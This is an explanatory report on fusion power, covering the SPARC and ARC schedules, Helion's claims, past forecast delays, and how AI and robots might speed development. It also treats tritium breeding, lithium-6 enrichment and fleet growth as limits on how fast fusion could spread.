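Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which grew out of MIT, has the most developed private programme. Its test machine, SPARC, is a compact tokamak near Boston with unusually strong magnets. Bob Mumgaard, who runs the company, said in July that SPARC was about 80 percent built and that construction should finish in early to mid 2027, according to Fusion Energy Base. In January, Fortune (2026) had reported that SPARC would be nearly complete by the end of 2026.

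SPARC's first goal is a *Q* above 1 in 2027. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) explains that this leaves a wide margin, because CFS designed the machine to exceed 10. Operators could reach the goal by running the magnets at full strength with a relatively calm plasma, or at lower strength with a plasma that insulates itself better at the edge. CFS had tested 13 of the 18 main magnets by late August. Shankland works for CFS, but the tests are real evidence that the magnets work, which had been the main worry of outside physicists.

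SPARC will not generate electricity. It should produce up to 140 megawatts of fusion power in ten-second bursts, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. A thousand full-power bursts would release as much fusion energy as ARC would in 21 minutes, so SPARC can test the plasma but can do little to test the reactor walls.

ARC, the power plant that would follow, would be built in Chesterfield County, Virginia. CFS and outside physicists published five peer-reviewed papers on its plasma in June 2026. The design would produce about 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power and deliver 400 megawatts of electricity to the grid, running for 15 minutes at a time with one-minute pauses, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *New physics papers lay firm foundation for CFS’ ARC fusion power plant*. With 21.5 megawatts of outside heating, its *Q* would be close to 50.

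The team ran about 100 detailed supercomputer simulations. *Steady state, core, operational optimization of an ARC-like tokamak* (2026) reports that the models behind the design give between 900 and 1,300 megawatts, with the more detailed models generally giving the lower figures. An earlier ARC design, in *ARC Physics Basis Status*, had a radius of 4.08 metres and assumed that the plasma would hold heat as well as a standard formula based on past tokamaks predicts. *ARC Physics Basis Overview* assumes only 90 percent of that and increases the radius to 4.62 metres, which makes the plasma's volume about 40 percent larger. This caution is sensible, but it makes the machine more expensive.

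The most obvious danger to a tokamak plant is a *disruption*, in which the plasma suddenly collapses. It can melt the surface of the wall and bend metal parts. CFS plans for about one disruption a day. It would inject gas to spread the heat, and would replace the vessel from time to time. *ARC disruption physics and strategy* (2026) calls the gas system preliminary and proposes an extra magnetic coil to close possible gaps.

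Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) aims to supply the grid from its ARC power plant in the early 2030s. An independent panel of 14 experts has reviewed ARC's "preconceptual" design for the US Department of Energy, and tests of tritium production are still to come, according to the company's *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity*. Construction of ARC is supposed to begin once SPARC, the company's demonstration machine, succeeds. CFS has raised about $4 billion, but the latest $1 billion will not cover ARC's full cost.

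### The other programmes

Helion, a company near Seattle, has promised fusion electricity sooner than any other company. It plans to squeeze a pulse of deuterium and helium-3 with magnets and collect electricity as the plasma pushes back, without a steam turbine. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft from a 50-megawatt plant called Orion by 2028.

Neuhauser (2026) reports in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that Helion's website no longer predicts electricity by 2028, only "initial operations", which the company does not define. A Helion executive said this summer that Orion would not reach full power in 2028, and 2029 or 2030 now looks like the earliest date. The contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether the plant must supply any power by then. Helion had said that an earlier prototype, Polaris, could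 demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024, but the goal for Polaris is now only to turn some fusion energy into electricity.

Two physicists published critical papers on Helion's approach this year. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner doubted that the fuel nuclei could stay much hotter than the electrons around them, which Helion needs because hot electrons radiate energy away. Helion replies that it recovers electricity far more efficiently than past estimates assumed, and that the pulse ends before the nuclei cool. Helion has published much less than its competitors, so outsiders cannot check these claims. Measuring the electricity going into and out of Polaris would answer most of the criticism.

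| Programme | At the end of 2026 | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC (CFS, United States) | about 80 percent built in July | *Q* above 1 in 2027 |
| ARC (CFS) | early design, site in Virginia | 400 MW in the early 2030s |
| Orion (Helion, United States) | under construction | initial operations in 2028 |
| Type One Energy (United States) | state licence | prototype, then a 400 MW plant by 2034 |
| General Fusion (Canada) | plasma at 1.1 keV | first plant around 2035 |
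| Pacific Fusion (United States) | pulsed-power prototypes, work begun on a test site | high gain this decade |
| Proxima Fusion (Germany) | design and development | net energy gain in the early 2030s |
| ITER (34 countries, in France) | under construction | plasma in 2034, energy-producing reactions in 2039 |
| BEST (China) | under construction | completion in 2027 |

Type One Energy wants to build a stellarator, which twists the magnetic field with specially shaped coils and so avoids the large plasma current that causes most disruptions. Tennessee has licensed its project, but the company will start with a prototype, according to WKMS's *Fusion power inches closer as Tennessee issues nation’s first license*. General Fusion (2026) announced in October that it had heated electrons to 1.1 keV by compressing a plasma with a solid metal wall. Its next target is 10 keV, so it is still at the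 first step. Pacific Fusion compresses its fuel with short electrical pulses. According to POWER, a prototype has passed 3,000 shots, but these test the reliability of the power supply, not the fusion. Proxima's date comes from UA.News' *Proxima aims to be first to launch pilot fusion plant*.

China's programme is large and harder to follow. Its BEST tokamak in Hefei, like SPARC, will burn deuterium and tritium. The Chinese institute that runs it and the European research consortium EUROfusion published a joint research plan of nearly 200 pages in late 2025, according to Commercial Fusion. This summer the institute finished testing a 582-tonne magnet coil, the largest ever made for fusion. Some reports described the coil as part of BEST, but its dimensions match the design for CFETR, a bigger machine that China has planned as a step towards a power plant (Fusion Energy Base, 2026).

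### Sceptics and the record of forecasts

Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, says a fusion plant will "never" be connected to the grid in the next five to ten years, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing a *Financial Times* report. He expects experimental machines to produce substantial power within a decade, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds. He thinks fusion will join the energy mix only in the last decade of this century. In an industry survey this year, 32 of 45 companies said they could deliver commercial power by 2040.

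Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, takes a position between them. He is confident that a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s. He then expects about ten years of testing, and a commercial plant around the middle of the century.

Bécoulet's point about short bursts applies more to the experiments than to the power plants that would follow them. SPARC's pulses are short partly because it doesn't need to carry heat away continuously. WEST held a much cooler plasma for 22 minutes, and ITER itself aims for pulses of several minutes. Nobody has tried the harder task of combining a long pulse, a high *Q* and a wall that survives. *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (2025) notes that ARC and STEP, a British prototype plant, extrapolate from decades of experiments with plasmas that never ignited. It asks whether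 CFS should use SPARC to settle certain questions of plasma control before finalizing ARC's design.

Both sides have a stake in the date. ITER is a slow public project that private companies hope to overtake, while start-ups need an early date to raise money. Investors put $3.8 billion into fusion start-ups in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. An unnamed fusion executive told the *Financial Times* that some companies make up their price forecasts.

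Past forecasts support the sceptics. At a United Nations conference in 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion energy within two decades. In 1976 American planners thought a demonstration plant could run by about 1990 with maximum funding or 2005 with moderate funding. Congress gave them less than either plan required, so that forecast failed partly for lack of money. Later projects had money and still ran late:

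| Project and goal | Early target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ITER, first plasma | 2016 | now 2034 |
| NIF, ignition | 2012 | December 2022 |
| SPARC, *Q* above 1 | 2025 | now 2027 |
| Polaris, net electricity | 2024 | goal withdrawn |

In 2006, ITER was forecast to take ten years, which has since grown to 28. In 2021, SPARC was forecast to take four years, which has since grown to six. If ARC's target is 2032, six years from now, a delay proportional to SPARC's would move it to 2035, and one proportional to ITER's would move it to about 2043. Two projects are a very small sample, but this range is a reasonable guide if AI does not change the pace. Cowley's estimate for a pilot plant falls within it.

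Progress can also be sudden, as it was at NIF. Its *Q* was 0.03 in 2017 and 0.09 in February 2021, then jumped to 0.69 that August, when the burning fuel began to heat itself strongly. Forecasts made in 2017 from the trend alone would have been far too pessimistic. A tokamak with a *Q* above 5, in which fusion supplies more than half the heat, might also behave differently from anything so far, for better or worse.

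### What advanced AI could shorten

Simulation is the clearest candidate for AI to speed up. Turbulence carries heat out of a plasma, and the best models of it are so slow that designers can run them for only a few cases. AI models trained on those results give approximate answers much faster, which would let engineers compare thousands of designs. *Impact of energetic alpha particles on core turbulence* (2026) describes ARC as one of the first fusion plants designed from the start with turbulence models based on fundamental physics. Automating more of the research would extend that approach to the wall, the magnets and the cooling system at once.

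Simulations have helped NIF increase its fusion output. In computer models, a sharp-edged layer of tungsten in the fuel capsule's shell appeared to make the shell mix with the fuel. Livermore's scientists made capsules in which the tungsten concentration rises and falls gradually, and two shots produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old design, according to the Russian report *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026). But NIF's history also shows the risk of relying on models alone. Simulations had led its scientists to expect ignition by 2012, and the best shots of 2013 reached a *Q* of 0.01.

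AI has also controlled real plasmas. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss physicists used a neural network to control the 19 magnetic coils of the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. It held plasma in several shapes and maintained two separate plasmas at once. In 2024 a Princeton-led team reported that a network at the DIII-D tokamak in California could predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjust the machine to avoid it. These results are relevant to preventing disruptions, but neither machine was burning tritium, and a power plant would have fewer sensors because neutrons destroy them.

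CFS is building a digital copy of SPARC with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the engineering company Siemens, according to Nuclear News' *CFS working with NVIDIA, Siemens on SPARC digital twin* (2026). The copy could make it faster to compare models with experiments once SPARC runs. The US government is giving CFS $85 million, partly for faster, radiation-resistant control electronics, according to Cadena 3's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems recibe $85 millones para mejorar semiconductores de fusión*.

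The evidence on AI-designed materials and machines is thinner. Hephaestus, a London company, announced in October that an AI search of tokamak designs had led it to a plasma with a reversed D shape, which experiments elsewhere suggest avoids one kind of instability. It also says its AI found several new superconductors, and that it has made them in the laboratory. The company plans a machine with a *Q* above 1 by 2030. A wall material would be harder to find this way, because nobody has data on how alloys behave after years of exposure to fusion neutrons, so a model would have little to learn from.

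### What still takes machines and time

Researchers still need to produce those data. Fission reactors can irradiate steel, but their neutrons create far less helium in it than fusion neutrons do. Spain is building an accelerator near Granada that will fire a beam at liquid lithium to make neutrons with nearly the same energy as those from fusion. It should start work in the 2030s. The neutrons will be most intense in a space smaller than a litre, which is enough for small samples but not for a section of wall with its welds and cooling pipes.

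Robots could build several such sources at once, which would allow more alloys to be tested but would not age any alloy faster. At the rate ARC's wall would be damaged, a sample needs two years to reach 60 displacements per atom. A stronger source could shorten that, but faster damage does not always have the same effect, because slower damage leaves more time for heat to repair the metal.

CFS plans to make the vessel replaceable and learn from the first plant. This is probably the fastest approach in a takeoff, because an economy with plenty of robots could build several pilot plants with different walls and accept that some would fail. The table compares two rough schedules. The first uses Cowley's ten years of testing and SPARC's construction time of about six years. The second assumes that AI finishes designs within months and that robots build a fusion plant in the 27 months estimated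 earlier for a large fission reactor.

| Step after SPARC reaches a high *Q* | Present pace (years) | Abundant AI labour (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the pilot plant's design | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Build the pilot plant | 6 | 2.25 |
| Run it and learn to repair it | 10 | 2 |
| Build the first commercial plant | 6 | 2.25 |
| Total | 23.5 | 7 |

If SPARC succeeds by 2028, the first schedule ends around 2051 and the second around 2035. Starting the commercial plant while the pilot is still running would save another two years, but risks repeating the pilot's mistakes. The 27 months may be too short for a fusion plant, since nobody has experience building one.

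AI could therefore bring commercial fusion forward by 15 years or more, but it is unlikely to bring it to within a year or two of the first successful experiment. An economy that doubled every year would grow 128-fold during those seven years, and it would have to use other sources of energy. One online commenter thought large-scale fusion plausible within five years of artificial general intelligence. That would require SPARC or a rival to succeed first, with almost no failures afterward.

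### Results that would fix the date

SPARC should provide the first evidence on ARC's schedule in 2027 or 2028. A *Q* just above 1 would confirm what most plasma physicists already expect. Repeated pulses near 10, with the wall protected from the exhaust heat and disruptions under control, would make ARC's early-2030s date believable. If SPARC reached a *Q* of only 2 or 3, CFS would have to redesign ARC, delaying it by years.

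Helion could show that fusion power will be ready sooner than other schedules project if Polaris or Orion produced more electricity than it used over many pulses and outsiders measured the result. A grid connection in 2028 without such a measurement would satisfy a contract but provide little evidence that the plant produces net electricity.

After that, the most useful result would be a pilot plant that delivers net electricity over a month, counting its pauses and disruptions. Operators would then have to open the vessel, replace the damaged parts by remote control and restart within weeks. A plant that did this twice would be close to commercial use, but if each repair took six months, it would still be an experiment regardless of its *Q*.

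## How fast fusion could spread once it works

Commonwealth Fusion Systems wants to deploy "thousands" of fusion plants, according to Nuclear News' *From SPARC to ARC* (2026). If the energy system grew tenfold, keeping nuclear power's present share of it would take about 10,000 plants the size of ARC, the company's planned 400-megawatt design. Tritium is the first obstacle, because every new plant needs a starting stock before it can breed its own.

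### A fuel that plants have to make

A gigawatt of fusion power takes about 350 billion billion reactions a second, and each one uses up a tritium nucleus. That comes to 56 kilograms of tritium in a year at full power. ARC, with 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power, would burn 62 kilograms.

The world's civil tritium stock is about 30 kilograms, according to *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026). Nearly all of it comes from heavy-water fission reactors of the Canadian CANDU type, where some of the deuterium in the water absorbs neutrons and becomes tritium. That stock would fuel one ARC plant for six months. It decays by about 5.5 percent a year, and ITER plans to use about 12 kilograms.

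Fusion plants therefore have to breed their own tritium in their lithium blankets, where a lithium-6 nucleus that absorbs a neutron splits into helium and tritium. But each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and the plant's steel absorbs some of the neutrons. Designers make up for this with beryllium or lead, whose nuclei can release two neutrons when a fast neutron hits them. The tritium breeding ratio is the number of tritium atoms made for each one burned.

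A new plant also needs enough tritium to run until its blanket starts to deliver. The time it takes to breed that much again is:

tritium doubling time = start-up inventory / ((tritium breeding ratio − 1) × tritium burned per year)

A fusion plant that needs 2 kilograms of tritium to start, burns 50 kilograms a year and breeds 1.05 kilograms for each kilogram it burns has a surplus of 2.5 kilograms a year. At that rate, it produces enough tritium to start a second plant in 0.8 years. A plutonium breeder reactor takes a decade or more to produce enough surplus fuel to start another.

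### What fuel-cycle models add

Only a small part of the tritium that enters the plasma burns before the pumps remove the rest. In a plant that burned 2 percent, the equipment would have to extract, clean and reinject 49 kilograms for every kilogram burned, and a little would leak or stick to the equipment at each step.

Meschini, Ferry and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling and analysis of the tritium fuel cycle*, simulated the tritium supply of an early 525-megawatt ARC design that burns 2 percent of the tritium injected and runs 70 percent of the time. The plant would need 1.14 kilograms of tritium to start. It would need a breeding ratio of 1.067 to double its stock in two years, or 1.113 to double it in one.

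At a ratio of 1.067 the simple formula gives 0.8 years, well under half the simulated time. A rough fit to the two results suggests that leaks and decay use up about 0.02 of the ratio, which would lengthen the time to 1.2 years. Most of the remaining gap comes from how doubling is defined. Meschini and colleagues count the stock as doubled only when the store alone holds twice the start-up load, not counting the tritium that has spread through the pumps, pipes and salt.

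Few things matter more than the share of its tritium that a fusion plant burns. ITER's designers expect 0.36 percent. With a share that low and poor fuelling, a large demonstration plant would need to breed 1.82 tritium atoms for each one it burned, while engineers think the most they can reach is 1.1 to 1.2. Abdou and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Physics and technology considerations for the deuterium–tritium fuel cycle* that present technology would not make a plant self-sufficient in tritium. They want plants to burn more than 2 percent and process the exhaust within one to four hours, which took 24 hours at a US test facility. They estimate that a 3-gigawatt plant would need about 11 kilograms of tritium to start, or under 5 with better technology.

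The tritium needed to start a plant grows in proportion to its fusion power, so smaller plants would not breed a second start-up load any faster. Smaller reserves would help more, because most of the load is held in case the fuel equipment breaks down. Without that reserve, an ARC-class plant with improved equipment could start on less than 200 grams.

*MANTA* (2024), a pilot-plant design, gives a faster doubling time. The plant would start on 440 grams of tritium and could fuel another plant every six months. In *Yinsen* (2026), a design for a small tokamak for ships and remote sites, running the plant 70 percent of the time instead of 40 would shorten the doubling time only slightly. Estimates for a single design can vary widely. Thea Energy's *Outlining Tritium Fuel Cycle Design and Modeling* (2025) gives a start-up load of 0.2 to 16 kilograms for the company's own plant.

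### The ratio nobody has measured

All these doubling times are sensitive to changes of a few hundredths in the breeding ratio, and no fusion plant exists in which to measure that ratio. Calculations for ARC-class designs give 1.053 with a nickel-alloy vessel and perhaps 1.2 with a vanadium alloy. *Conceptual design study for heat exhaust management* (2018) reports 1.08 with an added centimetre of beryllium.

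Neutron damage could reduce the surplus by creating defects in the metal that trap tritium. Meschini, Delaporte-Mathurin and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of D-T fuel cycles*, estimate that this would raise the required ratio by 3 percent and the start-up load by 20 percent. The table uses these figures and the rough fit above to estimate how long the 525-megawatt plant would take to breed fuel for a second one.

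| Breeding ratio | No trapping | With trapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1.053 | 1.7 years | about 6 years |
| 1.08 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 1.2 | 0.3 years | 0.4 years |

Tritium-breeding experiments so far have been tiny. In *BABY 1L*, Woller and Delaporte-Mathurin (2025) at MIT fired neutrons into a litre of molten salt and collected the tritium. The amount agreed very well with their simulation, which is encouraging for the nuclear data. But most neutrons escape from a litre of salt, so the experiment produced far less than one tritium atom per neutron. The next test, LIBRA, would use about a tonne of salt, and *Tritium speciation and transport in molten FLiBe* (2026) still lists it as planned.

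Jassby (2024), in *The fuel supply quandary of fusion power reactors*, doubts that blankets will ever replace all the tritium a plant burns and loses, and calls doubling time "unworkable". The published models do not support a conclusion that strong, but they would come close to it if the breeding ratio were 1.05 and a lot of tritium were trapped in the plant.

### Starting on deuterium, and fuels without tritium

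If each of the first plants needed about 2.4 kilograms of tritium, which is Meschini's figure scaled up to ARC's planned size, the civil stock could start about a dozen plants. Tritium now costs around $25 million a kilogram. At $2 billion a kilogram, the price limit in Meschini's market model, the first load for one ARC plant would cost nearly $5 billion.

Operators could avoid this by starting on deuterium alone. About half of deuterium-deuterium reactions make tritium directly, and the others release neutrons that can breed it. But these reactions are roughly a hundred times slower than deuterium-tritium reactions at the same temperature. A plant the size of ARC would probably make a kilogram of tritium a year at best, and it would draw power from the grid until it had enough to run normally. In a takeoff, starting a few dozen plants this way might be worthwhile, since their surplus tritium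 could then start the rest. Fission reactors could also make tritium on purpose, as one in Tennessee already does for American weapons.

Fuels that need no tritium are harder to burn. Deuterium and helium-3, which Helion plans to use, need a hotter plasma. Helium-3 is also about as scarce as tritium. It comes mostly from tritium decay, and Helion would have to make its own from deuterium. Hydrogen and boron are cheap, but they need temperatures around ten times higher than deuterium and tritium, and at those temperatures the plasma radiates away most of the energy it makes.

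### Lithium, beryllium and superconducting tape

A gigawatt of fusion power consumes only about 100 kilograms of lithium a year, but most designs need a large stock of lithium enriched in lithium-6, which makes up 7.5 percent of natural lithium. In *Lithium enrichment threatens to curb fusion deployment*, Ward, Pearson and colleagues (2026) estimate this stock at roughly 100 tonnes of lithium-6 per gigawatt, including a spare blanket. That is about as much as the United States made for its weapons programme between 1953 and 1963. A liquid blanket like ARC's does not wear out, so a plant with one might need only half as much.

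The only process that has separated lithium-6 at industrial scale uses mercury, which binds lithium-6 slightly more strongly than lithium-7. Producing one tonne of lithium-6 a year ties up 300 to 1,000 tonnes of mercury. To supply 200 plants a year, the process would need at least 6 million tonnes, roughly ten times the mercury that geologists have identified, a shortage that robots could not overcome. Lasers, special solvents and algae can also separate the isotopes, but nobody has demonstrated any of these methods at scale.

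Lithium itself is less of a problem. Ward and colleagues argue that 10,000 plants would hold a small fraction of the lithium in a billion electric cars. That is true of the lithium-6 in the plants, about a million tonnes, but separating it would require processing at least 13 million tonnes of natural lithium. Battery makers could use the remaining lithium.

At $5,000 a kilogram, lithium-6 would make up a quarter of the price of a $2 billion plant, and governments control exports of enriched lithium because it is used in hydrogen bombs. Blankets of natural lithium would avoid both problems, but in one European design enrichment to 60 percent raises the breeding ratio by about a quarter, so a plant without it would probably run short of tritium. Thinner steel walls would recover some of the loss, since each centimetre of steel lowers the ratio by 7 to 10 percent. One of the four researchers,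 Pearson, co-founded a company that develops breeding blankets.

Beryllium could run short sooner. ARC's salt is about 9 percent beryllium by weight. If each blanket held 500 tonnes of salt, the world's yearly output of about 350 tonnes of beryllium would supply about eight blankets. The roughly 100,000 tonnes in known deposits would supply about 2,200, though geologists have had little reason to look for more. Lead is far more plentiful, but liquid lead-lithium blankets need the most highly enriched lithium, up to 90 percent lithium-6.

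ARC's magnets also need superconducting tape, a metal strip with a thin coating that carries huge currents without resistance. SPARC, the test machine, needs about 10,000 kilometres of it and ARC will need more, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *How CFS is building a fusion factory*. No industry had made the tape on that scale, and Latitude Media reports that the company had to build up its own suppliers.

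10,000 plants would need at least 100 million kilometres of tape. At the usual width of 4 millimetres, that would cover about 400 square kilometres, much less than the area of solar panels that factories now make every year. The tape's coating has to be almost flawless along its whole length, which is much harder than making a solar cell, but automated factories do this kind of work well.

### Lopes Cardozo's growth curve

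Niek Lopes Cardozo, a fusion physicist at Eindhoven University of Technology who also co-wrote the lithium paper, argues that fusion would take decades to spread even if every material were plentiful.

Suppose the world ends up with 10,000 fusion plants that each last 50 years. Builders would then have to replace 200 a year. The argument is that investors would not pay for an industry that could build more than that, because part of it would stand idle once the fleet was complete. At 200 a year, the fleet would take about 50 years to build.

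The industry first has to grow to that size. Fission, wind and solar power all doubled every two to four years in their early decades. If fusion did the same, growth would change from exponential to steady when the fleet reached this share of its final size:

(doubling time / 0.69) / plant lifetime

With a three-year doubling time and plants that last 50 years, the share is about 9 percent of the full fleet, or 870 plants. Ten commercial plants in 2050 would grow to 870 around 2069, and the fleet would be complete around 2115.

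Long construction also slows learning, because engineers cannot use the lessons of one generation until its plants have been built and run for a while. If growth is fast, the industry may have built a hundred copies of a mediocre design by then. Lopes Cardozo and Samuel Ward therefore recommend developing five to ten designs in parallel.

### Which premises a takeoff would break

Jewell (2024), in *Commentary on 'the interplay of the innovation cycle'*, welcomes the model but points out that it assumes a market that does not grow. That assumption would be the first to fail in a rapid energy expansion. If demand for energy doubled every few years, an industry that built 200 plants a year would always have more orders than it could fill. Idle factories would also matter less to investors who had recovered their money within a few years.

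History suggests that the curve is not a firm limit. *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal* (2025), an independent analysis of the same trade-off, finds that fission expanded about three times faster than a steady industry could have sustained. A long slump in reactor building followed. Solar power is a more recent test. Lopes Cardozo and Ward found signs that it had switched to steady growth around 2016, and calculated that it would level off at an average output of 300 to 400 gigawatts unless the trend changed. Average solar output was about 320 gigawatts in 2025 and was still doubling every three years.

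The need to learn from each generation of plants is a stronger reason to expect fusion to spread slowly. If robots took 27 months to build a plant and engineers then watched it run for a year, each generation would take more than three years. An economy that doubled every year would grow almost tenfold in that time. Robots could build many designs at once, but engineers would still have to wait for the plants to run before learning from them.

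*Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) predicts that siting, permits and finance will limit growth, along with supply chains. Cheap labour would ease permits and finance more than siting. Costs may also fall slowly. The blog Live in the Future reports a study by Tang, Noll and Schmidt that predicts fusion will get only 2 to 8 percent cheaper with each doubling of capacity. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the cost by 18 to 57 percent.

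The table shows how long a fleet would take to grow to 10,000 plants from a dozen, which is about as many as the present tritium stock could start.

| Growth | Years from 12 plants to 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Lopes Cardozo's curve, three-year doubling at first | about 65 |
| Doubling every 3 years throughout | 29 |
| Doubling every 2 years | 19 |
| Doubling every year | 10 |
| Doubling every 6 months | 5 |

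One to two years looks like a reasonable estimate of the fusion fleet's doubling time if blankets breed as much tritium as designers calculate and another way to enrich lithium works. Construction time would then matter as much as tritium supply. Meschini and colleagues note that fission reactors finished in 2021 had a median construction time of 88 months. At that pace, a plant that doubled its tritium every year would have to store the surplus for years. If robots cut construction to 27 months and the fleet doubled every year, builders would have to start building most plants before the tritium to fuel them existed.

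If AI and robots brought the first commercial plants forward to about 2035, a fleet that doubled every year would reach 10,000 plants around 2045. One that doubled every two years would reach that number around 2054.

### Tests of the replication rate

LIBRA would give the first useful check on breeding, because its tonne of salt would catch many more neutrons than a litre and its operators have to account for all the tritium. Agreement with simulations to within one or two percent would make the calculated ratios for full blankets much more believable. SPARC could show what share of its tritium a strongly heated plasma burns. A share above 2 percent would support Meschini's doubling times, while one near ITER's 0.36 percent would mean plants might never breed enough tritium to fuel themselves.

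The decisive test would be for the first pilot plant to run for a year on tritium from its own blanket and end with more than it started with, after its operators had replaced the inner wall and recovered the tritium trapped there. For materials, the most useful evidence would be a factory that made several tonnes of lithium-6 a year without mercury, or a natural lithium blanket with a measured tritium breeding ratio above one. The construction time of the fifth or tenth plant of one design would be a better guide than the first plant's to how fast builders could copy it.
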